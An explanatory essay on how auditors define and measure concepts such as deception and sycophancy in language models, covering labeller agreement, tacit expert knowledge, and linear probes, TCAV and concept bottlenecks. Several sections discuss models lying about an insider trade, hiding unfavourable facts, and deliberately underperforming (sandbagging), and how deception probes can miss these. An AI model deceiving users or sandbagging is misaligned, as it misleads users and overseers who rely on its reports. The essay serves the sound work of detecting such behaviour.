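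Researchers also disagree about what else counts as deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) includes failing to acknowledge uncertainty, so a chatbot that confidently stated a guess could qualify. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires the deceiver to privately keep an accurate picture of the truth, which would rule that chatbot out. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) excludes persuasion, where the system acts as though what it is promoting is true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the unsettled question of whether a model deceives strategically when it is only playing a deceptive character. The answer affects a lot of data, because role-play makes deception much easier to induce.

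Sycophancy roughly means telling users what they want to hear, but here too researchers use the word in several senses. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring it. They also criticised the field for not checking whether people perceive the models' responses as sycophantic.

Suppose a user writes, "I was right to quit after that argument with my boss. Don't you agree?" The benchmark in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) treats agreement with the user's opinion as sycophantic, whether or not the opinion is accurate, so a simple yes would count. Under the rules in *SyPS* (2026), a reply is sycophantic only if it validates the user's framing or conclusion, so sympathy alone would not count. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards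 it, and the answer gets worse as a result. If quitting was the right decision, a simple yes would presumably not be sycophantic under this definition, because the third condition would not be met.

Harmfulness is broader still. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that a policy against "offensive language", for example, does not settle whether a teacher may quote such language. Shaw and Gaines would call many of these disputes conflicts, because researchers are using one term for different distinctions.

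### Measuring agreement between labellers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two people label the same way, but that share can be high by chance. Suppose two auditors read the same 100 transcripts. Auditor A marks 20 as deceptive, auditor B marks 25, and 12 of the transcripts are marked by both.

| | B: deceptive | B: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: deceptive** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
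| **A: not deceptive** | 13 | 67 | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 67 = 79 transcripts, or 79%. If each had picked the same number of transcripts at random, both would have marked a given transcript deceptive with probability 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, and both would have cleared it with probability 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Chance alone would therefore produce 65% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the auditors actually achieved:

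κ = (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.40.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most of the 79% agreement came from transcripts that neither auditor found suspicious. Of the 33 transcripts that at least one auditor marked, both marked only about a third.

Agreement between people labelling sycophancy varies a good deal across published studies. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three people judged whether 200 answers were sycophantic. Each pair agreed about 94% of the time, and the overall kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, three annotators labelled 48 conversations and agreed 86% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.67. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), labellers judged whether a response suggested that the user had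 done something wrong, and they agreed 75% of the time on average.

In all three cases, most or all of the labellers were authors of the work. They had presumably discussed the concept for months, so outsiders given the same written instructions might well agree less. High agreement within a team also doesn't show whether another team would define the concept the same way.

### A probe trained on one auditor's labels

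Suppose someone trains a probe on auditor A's labels and it learns them perfectly. On the 100 transcripts, it flags the same 20 that A did. Scored against B's labels, it catches 12 of the 25 deceptive transcripts, or 48%, and wrongly flags 8 of the 75 honest ones, or 11%. Its accuracy is 79%, compared with 75% for a probe that never flags anything.

B would probably conclude that the probe is poor, although it reproduces A's judgement exactly. More data from A won't help, because the probe could do better on B's labels only by departing from A's. An auditor may also make the opposite error, reading that a probe is 99% accurate and assuming that it detects what they themselves mean by deception, when the figure only measures how well it matches somebody else's labels.

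Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. If one model mostly produces transcripts that only auditor A labels deceptive, and another mostly produces transcripts that only auditor B does, each auditor's probe will score a different model as more deceptive.

### Is disagreement worth keeping?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat these disagreements as a measurement problem. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes judgements about safety as subjective and shaped by culture, and cites work that treats disagreement as a sign of diverse values. On this view, taking a majority vote would throw away information. Builders of expert systems had a similar idea. Shaw and Gaines warned against forcing a false consensus and suggested tagging each rule with the expert it came from, and a program called Aquinas let its users ask for dissenting opinions.

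Auditors could likewise keep several definitions and train a probe for each. This keeps the disagreement visible, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. With the two auditors' labels, a report could give the rate of deception as 12% (both auditors), 20% (auditor A), 25% (auditor B) or 33% (either auditor). A developer who chose the definition after seeing the results would probably choose a flattering one. Keeping several definitions works better if everyone agrees beforehand which result would block a release.

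Auditors could also record how sure they are. The annotators for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* could call a conversation indeterminate. *SyPS* left out the unclear cases when it compared a model's labels with human ones, so the 86% agreement it reports covers only cases clear enough to label. In an audit, the borderline cases may matter most. A single average can also hide the kind of uncertainty involved. Dieckmann and colleagues cite a study of foodborne illness that distinguished experts who were confident but disagreed from experts who disagreed and were also unsure of their own estimates. If half the auditors are certain that a transcript is deceptive and half are certain that it isn't, averaging their answers to 50% makes them all look undecided.

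A third option is to split the concept into parts that are easier to judge, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, agreement was much lower when people had to say which type of drift had occurred in a model's reasoning, with kappa between pairs of people falling to 0.35–0.46. Pathologists classifying abnormal prostate tissue had similar trouble in *Interobserver reproducibility in the diagnosis of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia*, where kappa was 0.33 with six categories and 0.61 after the researchers merged these into three. Part of that improvement is automatic, since merging neighbouring categories turns near misses into agreement. Still, the pathologists never agreed unanimously on the mildest grade, and the researchers took this as support for leaving it out of biopsy reports.

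Agreement varied across the three conditions for sycophancy. Alpha was 0.72 for whether the answer had got worse, higher than for the overall verdict, but only 0.46 for whether the user had given a cue. Splitting the verdict did not make every judgement easier, but it showed which instruction needed rewriting. It will probably help most when each condition is something the labeller can point to in the transcript.

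Shkolnikov's way of subdividing deception relies less on labellers, because experiments on the model can answer some of the questions. An auditor can look at the scores the model gave to each possible answer to see whether it preferred the false one, or favoured the true one and produced the false one through random sampling. An auditor can also test whether the model favours a falsehood because it brings an advantage. In a simulated stock-trading task, denying an insider trade that took place protects the profit, while admitting to one that never happened gains nothing. If the model favours only the profitable lie, that is some evidence that the advantage of misleading the user affects its choice, but if it favours both falsehoods, it may just be bad at reporting what it did.

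### Mistakes, unclear wording and different values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons why people label the same text differently. Some labellers misunderstand the task, for instance by judging a whole conversation when the instructions were to judge only the model's reply. Better training and checking can fix that. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, and whoever wrote it needs to clarify it. And sometimes people understand the policy the same way but hold different values, which calls for discussion about whose view should count and how.

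To find out which reason applies, the team inferred each labeller's rules from their labels, much as Ben-David and Mandel did with the students' grades. It did not ask the labellers to explain themselves, partly because people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable. A language model first listed safety-related words and phrases in a large dataset, and the team reduced these to 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software marked which concepts were present in each text. The team then fitted a simple model for each labeller to show which concepts or combinations of concepts led that person to call a text unsafe.

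The concepts describe what is in a text without judging it. If one labeller's model gives mentions of weapons heavy weight and another's gives them none, the two people should therefore differ in how they judge weapons. These models predicted the labels of AI annotators with more than 80% accuracy. The team also applied the method to human labellers and found systematic differences in safety priorities between demographic groups. Like rule induction, though, the method can use only the attributes on its list.

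In practice, the second and third reasons can be hard to separate. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy under which a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but nobody can make it precise without deciding whose idea of freedom to adopt.

Auditors A and B could sort their 21 disputed transcripts along these lines. They might find that A had missed a line in some, and that others involved role-play, which the instructions did not mention. Some disputes might remain even after they corrected the labels and rewrote the instructions. Suppose a chatbot tells a frightened patient that a routine operation "always goes well", and a feature shows that the true complication rate was active in the model as it wrote this. Both auditors could accept that the model had the correct figure available, but A might still consider the reply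 a kindness and B a deception. They could not determine from the model's features which of these an audit ought to report.

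## Concepts that experts use but cannot state

Shaw and Gaines could compare their geographers because each could name attributes and rate every mapping technique on them. Some experts can't do this. They routinely classify cases correctly, but when asked how, they say they just see it.

Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, called this kind of knowledge tacit. A cyclist can stay upright but may have no idea how they do it, or a completely wrong idea. Polanyi argued that we rely on some things to attend to others. The cyclist relies on many small muscular movements while attending to the ride, and would ride worse if they attended to the movements instead.

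Polanyi thought we could make knowledge less tacit by turning our attention to its parts. He cites experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. They came to expect the shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. Once somebody had pointed out the right ones, people could easily see them for themselves. Popular accounts often go further than Polanyi. The business website Commoncog, for example, describes tacit knowledge as knowledge "that can't be explicitly communicated".

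In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi distinguishes clues at the edge of our attention, which we could look at if we wanted to, from clues we cannot experience directly. In another experiment he cites, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could observe the twitch only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times.

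An expert who can't state a concept may therefore be in any of these situations:

- **The concept is unstated.** Nobody has put it into words, but somebody could.
- **People recognise the concept but can't define it.** They reliably pick out instances, yet no description they give would let a stranger do the same.
- **The concept is missing.** No person has it, so nobody can define it or recognise an instance.

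The sociologist Harry Collins, whose scheme Commoncog summarises, sorts tacit knowledge by its cause. Some is tacit because of how people relate to each other (an expert may not want to share it), some because it depends on the body, and some because it depends on a society. This helps explain why an expert does not put the knowledge into words, but an engineer also needs to know whether someone else could.

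### A one-minute lesson in chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, to avoid feeding birds that will never lay. A professional sexer can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour, looking at each for around half a second. Philosophers like the example because sexers often say they don't know how they decide. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes a sexer who recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

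Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for a difference between male and female chicks that a sexer could have put into words. Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find one in a published set of 18 pictures, without success. He and Shiffrar then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Carlson circled a bump about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. When the two psychologists compared the circled regions, they noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it was the right one.

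They turned this into an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. It explained where to find the bead and described the male's as round, "like a ball or watermelon", and the female's as pointed or flattish. People with no experience of chick sexing judged the 18 pictures, and half of them then read the sheet before judging the pictures again in a different order.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
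|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | – |

After a minute's reading, the novices scored higher than professionals who had done the job for an average of 24 years. They had also begun to make the same mistakes as the professionals, and the picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups rose from 0.21 to 0.82. In one picture, the camera angle made a female's concave bead look convex, and all five professionals called the chick a male. This suggests that the professionals also relied on the shape of the bead, whether or not they would have said so.

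The novices were still not chick sexers, though. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals disliked working from photographs. With a live chick, they can press on the bead and watch it change, and they reported accuracies above 99%. Biederman and Shiffrar also studied the test pictures when they worked out the rule, so the 84% may overstate how well it works on new pictures.

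Their sheet also left out much of what takes sexers years to learn. The professionals said they had needed two or three months to become 95% accurate, but two to six years to reach their best. They spent the extra time learning rare "types" of chick, in which the shape of the bead is not apparent. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid one cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, which made the rare types worth learning. At 95% accuracy, a sexer would have earned 95 cents on every hundred chicks and paid $1.75 in charges.

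Chick sexing therefore appears to involve two of the situations above. The shape of the bead was at most a half-stated concept, since some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". The rare types are closer to concepts that people recognise but can't define. Nobody knows whether a patient investigator could have defined them too. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest teaching them with an album of labelled pictures, so that trainees wouldn't have to wait years to see enough examples.

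### Does tacit mean inexpressible?

The experiment is good evidence against the popular view that nobody can put tacit knowledge into words. People who had never held a chick learned, from a single page, a distinction that sexers had learned by handling thousands of birds. The experiment is weaker evidence against Polanyi, who accepted that studying a skilled person's movements can reveal what they do, but denied that such a description is enough to give somebody else the skill. Biederman and Shiffrar agreed with him, at least about chick sexing, and doubted that their novices could match professionals on the job, because the work also takes very dexterous hands.

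Horsey argues that even recognition that feels instantaneous depends on separate cues. In one set of experiments, people asked whether a word named a flower often said yes to "rows". They must have been converting the letters into sounds without noticing, though most readers have the impression that they take in a whole word at a glance. Birdwatchers similarly identify distant birds by an overall look that they call "jizz". A crowd of them once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz none of them knew. When it came close, it proved to be a very common species that had lost its tail, so the tail was evidently one of the cues they relied on.

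Even if Horsey is right that there is always something for an investigator to find, the cues may be too many to write down. Polanyi's best example is the human face, which most people can pick out at once from any number of others. The British police had a file of 550 facial features, from which a witness chose the eyes, lips and chin closest to the suspect's, but the resulting picture was only one clue among others. People had plenty of words for the parts of a face, but listing the parts did not define it.

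### Michie's claim about complexity

Michie thought that the more complex a skill is, the less of it experts can state, and that the rest is "beyond access by anybody including the expert". He called his laboratory's tests of this "conclusive" but gave no figures for them.

Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) repeat the claim in almost the same words in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report from the Turing Institute in Glasgow. This time they introduce it with "it seems", and again they give no figures.

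The claim is plausible but hard to test. Measuring what share of a skill an expert has left unstated requires a complete account of the skill to compare with the expert's version, and no such account exists for medicine or plant pathology. The test also requires a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on how well experts explain themselves, because otherwise the claim becomes true by definition.

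The closely studied cases do not form a neat pattern. The students who graded lecturers combined only four scores, yet their rules were poor. Chick sexing was reputed to be an extraordinarily difficult perceptual skill, but much of it depended on the shape of one bump. Michie could fairly reply that chick sexing is hard to learn without being complex, and that a few exceptions don't refute a general tendency. But "beyond access by anybody" is too strong, because two psychologists found the rule about convex and concave beads with help from Carlson, who had not volunteered it.

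### Two bishops against a knight

Chess endgames come close to having the complete account that other skills lack. When only a few pieces are left, a computer can work out the result of every possible position. It starts with positions where the game is already decided and works backward one move at a time until it can classify no more. The resulting database gives the best moves in each of these positions and the number of moves to the end.

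In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built a database for the chess endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight. Since 1851, chess books had taught that the side with the knight could draw by placing the knight diagonally next to a corner square, with the king beside it. Thompson's database showed that the bishops win against this defense too, and from nearly every other position, though it can take 66 moves.

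John Roycroft, an English specialist in endgames, agreed to find out how much of this a person could master. He had already played a simpler ending, rook against knight, perfectly in a test against a database. For the harder ending, he studied for about three months with books and some sample wins, then played ten positions against the database, which defended perfectly. He won eight and gave up on the other two after about 70 moves each. He used about 2.6 times as many moves as perfect play required. Michie and Hayes-Michie reprint his account of the harder ending.

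Roycroft then had unlimited access to the database. In a second test, on ten new positions, he won seven and abandoned two. The last ended after 105 moves, nine short of the win, when somebody misplayed a move passed on by telephone. This time he needed about twice as many moves as perfect play. With only ten games in each test, the apparent improvement may have come from practice or easier positions, and Roycroft himself called the measure crude.

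Roycroft's record of the first period of study ran to more than 200 pages, and he coined terms as he went. When Black's king and knight stand side by side midway between two corners, they threaten to take refuge in either, and Roycroft called this a "pseudo-fortress". White can break it up by aiming the bishops so that they control a two-by-two block of squares, which Roycroft called a "box". To push the box one row up the board, both bishops have to cross to the opposite side. This explained bishop moves that had seemed to lead away from the action and had made no sense to him.

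Roycroft described both concepts clearly once he had formed them, but he was held back because he needed more. In one position, the only perfect move was to put a bishop on the edge of the board, and after months with the database he could describe the move only as "mysterious".

Tournament players had the same difficulty. Roycroft checked a 1978 game between József Pintér and the grandmaster David Bronstein against the database. Bronstein, who had the bishops, played the best move on only 26 of 49 turns. At one point, he moved his king to the wrong one of two adjacent squares, which added ten moves to the shortest win. Pintér kept hurrying his knight towards the refuge recommended in the books, which worsened his position. Experts can go wrong by relying on a concept they have, such as this refuge, as well as by lacking one.

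### Thirteen invitations and three replies

Michie and Hayes-Michie use the term "ultra-complex domain" for a problem area so complex that either no effective human concepts for it exist or expert brains cannot construct any. These are very different conditions, and the absence of a concept does not show that people cannot construct one. People kept poultry for millennia without an effective concept for sexing day-old chicks. In the 1920s, Japanese researchers found what to look for, and the concept was simple enough to teach in a one-page lesson.

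Since Roycroft had partly mastered two bishops against a knight, the team moved on to queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent 13 chess experts one computed win of 71 moves. He asked them to describe its main features, such as phases of play, and to suggest names for any patterns. As an example, he included his own division of the earlier ending into five phases. Three experts replied, all asking to remain anonymous. Michie and Hayes-Michie say the response was poor because the experts were "apparently awed by the complexity of the problem".

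That is one possible reason, but the letter also asked busy people to analyse 71 difficult moves and mentioned no payment. Michie and Hayes-Michie call all 13 recipients grandmasters, although their own list gives that title to only four. They also had nothing to compare the response with, so three replies might be normal for a request like this. If they had sent an easy ending to another 13 experts and received 12 replies, the low response to the difficult one would have been informative.

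Of the experts who replied, one saw no phases at all, only recurring features, such as the queen's sudden moves to distant squares. Another described three phases, which ended after moves 10, 43 and 71, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. A third, who wrote the longest reply, divided the same moves into four phases, with breaks after moves 5, 24 and 60. If the win had natural phases, we might expect experts to agree roughly on at least one break.

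The writer of the longest reply doubted their own division of the win into phases. They wondered whether players invent such phases to make a long manoeuvre manageable, and suspected that there was no organised pattern from which a player could work out which manoeuvre should come next. They recognised every manoeuvre they noticed in the win from earlier chess, but added that the computer might have used new ones and that "for just this reason I have failed to perceive them".

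This remark shows why it is so hard for people to notice that they lack a concept. It also leaves open whether there was one to find. Better concepts might have made the 71 moves intelligible, or perfect play in this ending may have no description much shorter than the database itself. We can't tell which from three replies and ten silences. Roycroft's test, in which people study the ending and then try to win it, would be better. Others have used machines to look for the concepts, first with programs that invented concepts for people to name and, much later, by searching inside the chess program AlphaZero.

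### Filling gaps in a concept vocabulary

When a colleague can't define "misleading", auditors should first assume that the concept can be stated but hasn't been, because better questions may draw out a definition with little effort. Biederman and Shiffrar probably learned more by asking Carlson where he looked than they would have by asking for his rule. Auditors could similarly ask the colleague to mark the words that made each answer misleading, then compare the marked passages and propose a definition for the colleague to criticise.

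If that fails but the colleague still labels the same transcripts the same way a month later, the auditors can train a probe on those labels without a definition. Polanyi held that any definition of things in the world ultimately depends on pointing at instances, so by his account a definition would have relied on examples too. But the quality of the labels matters more when there is no definition to check them against. Sexers who disagreed about a chick could cut it open and look at its sex organs, but auditors usually have no equivalent way to check whether an answer is misleading.

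Questioning experts and labelling examples both fail when nobody has the concept, because nobody can describe it or pick out its instances. Thompson's database labelled every position with the number of moves to a win, but none of those labels identified a box or a pseudo-fortress. Auditors can likewise record every wrong answer a model gives without having a concept for what produced the errors. If they extract an unfamiliar feature that explains the errors, somebody still has to work out what it means. Roycroft spent months with a database that gave the best move in any position, which suggests that this work may be slow.

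## Testing a model for concepts that people have defined

Auditors who have a definition of deception, or at least labels they trust, can use a probe to test a model for deception. Probes are often almost perfect on examples like those they were trained on, but they do much worse on unfamiliar ones. A high score may also come from the wording of the examples and have little to do with the concept.

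### From labels to a verdict

To build a probe for deception, an auditor labels a set of transcripts, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. Each token has its own activation, so the auditor usually averages them to get a single vector **x** for each transcript. A linear probe then computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here **w** holds one weight for each number in the activation, and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which the auditor treats as the probability that the transcript is deceptive. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts **w** and *b* until *p* is high for the transcripts labelled deceptive and low for the others.

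Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two, and training produces **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −2:

| Transcript | Label | Activation | **w** · **x** + *b* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deceptive | (3, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | deceptive | (4, 2) | 4 | 0.98 |
| 3 | honest | (1, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | honest | (2, 3) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | none yet | (3, 3) | 1 | 0.73 |

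A threshold of 0.5 would flag transcript 5, but one of 0.9 would not. Auditors often choose a threshold that flags about 1% of harmless answers.

The AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, with 0.5 for chance. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can make a probe look more useful than it is. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with an AUC of 0.936 on one set containing 139 lies. At a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe caught none of the lies. They scored higher than most of the honest answers in the same set, but fell below the threshold.

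### Measuring whether the output depends on the concept

A probe shows that an auditor can read a concept from a model's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for checking whether the model's output also responds to that concept.

To find out whether stripes matter to an image classifier's recognition of zebras, a user collects photos of striped things and some random photos, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector **v** is the direction that runs straight across the boundary, from "not striped" to "striped". For each zebra photo, the method calculates how fast the model's zebra score would rise if the activation moved slightly in that direction:

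*S* = **g** · **v**

The gradient **g** lists how much the score rises for a small increase in each number of the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which *S* is positive.

The deception probe above also defines a direction, (2, −1), which must be divided by its length, 2.24. Suppose the gradient of the model's decision whether to recommend a product is (3, 1). Then *S* = (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 2.24 = 2.24, so moving towards "deceptive" makes the recommendation more likely. If the gradient is (1, 2), *S* = (1 × 2 − 2 × 1) / 2.24 = 0, so the recommendation does not respond to the direction, even though the probe separates the labelled transcripts perfectly in both cases.

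Even a random set of photos produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They used this test to reject a spurious result in which dots seemed to matter for classifying zebras.

Tests with TCAV showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to one network's recognition of aprons, although nobody had trained the network to classify gender. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, the prediction of the mildest grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor whom the team consulted said she would like to tell it to give those aneurysms less weight. A weakness of the TCAV score is that it counts only whether *S* is positive, so a concept with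 a tiny positive effect on every image gets the maximum score.

### Building a model around named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, forced the model to use concepts that people had defined. The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts these concepts from the input, and the second part makes the final prediction from them alone. As in rule induction with ID3, people supply the vocabulary and an algorithm learns how to combine its terms.

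One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts from radiology, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its typical error on a scale from 0 to 3 was 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. For identifying birds from 112 attributes, the best version misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Users could also correct a concept and see the prediction change. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values reduced the error to about 0.3.

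But the bottleneck can leak. The first part may output 0.83 for "bone spur" on one x-ray and 0.87 on another, and the second part can learn to use that difference as a code for something else in the image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that this leakage makes the concepts less meaningful and corrections to them less effective. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so a concept may not mean what its name suggests even when the model's designers chose the name. Proposed remedies for leakage include training the two parts separately and allowing only yes or no for each concept. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that appeared to bypass their concepts less also responded more to corrections, though a larger bottleneck might explain the difference.

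Auditors usually receive a finished model and cannot rebuild it around a bottleneck. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on the ordinary networks, the probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. The ordinary network was slightly better at naming birds, so it evidently did not need to represent every concept that birders use in a form that a linear probe could read.

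### Twenty-six legal factors in three language models

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) tests language models for concepts that experts defined for CATO, a program from the 1990s. CATO represents trade-secret disputes with 26 factors, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side. For example, it helps the defendant if the plaintiff took no security measures. Some factors differ only slightly. One applies if somebody could learn the secret by taking the product apart, and another applies if the defendant actually did so.

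Real cases mix many factors, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each built around one factor. A second model checked every passage against all 26 factor definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The corpus had 6,992 passages with a factor, between 217 and 324 for each factor, and 901 with none. In a human check of 220 random passages, with the models' labels hidden, the human and model labels agreed on 217 (98.6%).

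The team trained probes on about half of the passages and tested them on the rest, using three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B). For every factor in every model, the best probe had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000. Zhang and Ashley used the test passages to choose the best of three layers, which inflates the scores slightly, but this can hardly matter with scores this high.

They then replaced the full activation with a few features from published sparse autoencoders, choosing the features that best separated the training passages. The average AUC across the 26 factors, at the middle of the three layers, was:

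| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| One selected | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Five selected | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

At the best layer for each factor, single features had AUCs from 0.861 to 1.000. The lowest was for a defendant's use of materials under confidentiality restrictions, where using five features raised the AUC to 0.970. For information obtained by deception, one feature had an AUC of at least 0.999 in every model. But that feature responds to stories about somebody being deceived, which is different from the model deceiving its user.

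The study's most important result comes from its control, a classifier that Zhang and Ashley trained only on the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage, without access to a language model. It also scored almost perfectly. Three of the four sample passages that illustrate missing security measures contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls", so a classifier could identify those three by looking for "access controls", without any knowledge of the law.

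The study therefore shows that the activations contain information about all 26 factors, but not that the models represent the legal distinctions themselves. Any model that processes a passage will carry information about its wording, and here the wording was enough to identify the factors. The human check shows only that the labels fit the definitions, so it does not establish whether the probes learned those definitions.

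Zhang and Ashley suggest a harder test, using passages that change the legal facts while keeping most of the words. If the defendant had left *its own* files on an unprotected drive, the passage would keep nearly all the same phrases, but the factor would be absent. A word counter would probably still detect the factor. If a probe correctly found it absent, that would be much better evidence that the model represents who failed to protect what.

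The single features already give some reason for doubt. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature best predicted both that somebody could take the product apart to learn the secret and that the defendant had done so. Passages about the mere possibility make up only a few percent of the negative examples for the second concept, so a feature could score well without telling the two apart, even though the difference would matter a great deal to a lawyer.

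### What a positive result establishes

A successful probe shows that its label can be predicted from the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued in 2019 that this is not enough to show that the model represents the concept, because the probe may have learned the task itself. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) cites this argument as one reason for caution about probes that monitor for deception.

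Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem with a control task, in which every word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in a model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised which label goes with each word. If a probe scores 95% on the real concept and 90% on the arbitrary labels, most of its accuracy on the concept may come from its own capacity to learn. Scores of 95% and 55% would be stronger evidence that the model represents the concept.

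A control task would not have exposed the problem with the legal factors, because in that case the wording really did predict the label. Exposing it requires a control for the text. Al Zami and colleagues had a particularly clean one, from a set of transcripts in which models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Llama 3.3 70B gave 78 false denials and 112 honest ones in exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer," so no classifier that sees only the reply can separate them.

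The team first tried directions based on role-play. They subtracted the model's average activation when playing honest characters from its average when playing deceptive ones. The three main versions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 on the identical denials. They did not clearly beat 1,000 random directions, whose central 95% of scores reached as high as 0.733.

A different direction, built to mark whether the model knows the answer, scored 0.793. It also beat the random directions on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. This control is still incomplete because the false and honest denials were responses to different questions, so the direction may partly track the topic.

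None of these controls shows that the model *uses* the information. To show that, auditors need to intervene, for example by adding a direction to the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Al Zami and colleagues did this in 27 scenarios that gave Llama an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding a role-play direction reduced disclosure from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means the model always revealed the fact. Two random directions had no such effect. The direction from a conventional probe reduced disclosure by only 0.09, which could have been chance.

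The role-play direction clearly affected the model's answers, but the answers also began to sound like the deceptive characters. The direction may have changed how the model spoke and reduced disclosure only as a side effect. Auditors learn more from an intervention when they can check that it changed only the concept they intended.

An intervention may fail because auditors pushed in the wrong direction. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared six ways of constructing a direction for a concept, across 15 tasks and ten models. Directions built from activations were best at detecting the concept, while those built from gradients, which measure how the output depends on the model's internals, were best at changing behaviour. A model may therefore use a concept even if its behaviour doesn't change when auditors push along the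 direction their probe found.

### What a negative result can mean

A probe for deception may find nothing because the model has no such concept, but several more ordinary explanations are also possible. Auditors should rule these out before reporting that a model is free of deception.

The concept may be present in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose it is present when exactly one of two numbers in the activation is high, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are positive examples and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are negative. For a linear probe to get the positive examples right, *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must both be above zero, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, must be above zero too. To get the negative examples right, *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must both be below zero, but they add up to the same sum, so no linear probe can classify all four examples correctly. A nonlinear probe can, but its successes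 need stricter controls because it can learn more by itself.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a concept. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them within prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these. Using the maximum of a moving average instead reduced the misses to 2%, but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts.

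The choice of layer also matters. Al Zami and colleagues' conventional probe had an AUC of 0.936 at layer 40 of Llama when separating false denials from honest answers in the hazardous-question set. The same method at layer 20 had an AUC of 0.109, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more likely to be lies than the false denials.

A probe can score poorly even when the model represents the relevant information, because the probe has learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and its AUC was only 0.606. A probe trained on examples of sandbagging, using the 100 main directions of variation in the *role-play* activations, reached 0.869.

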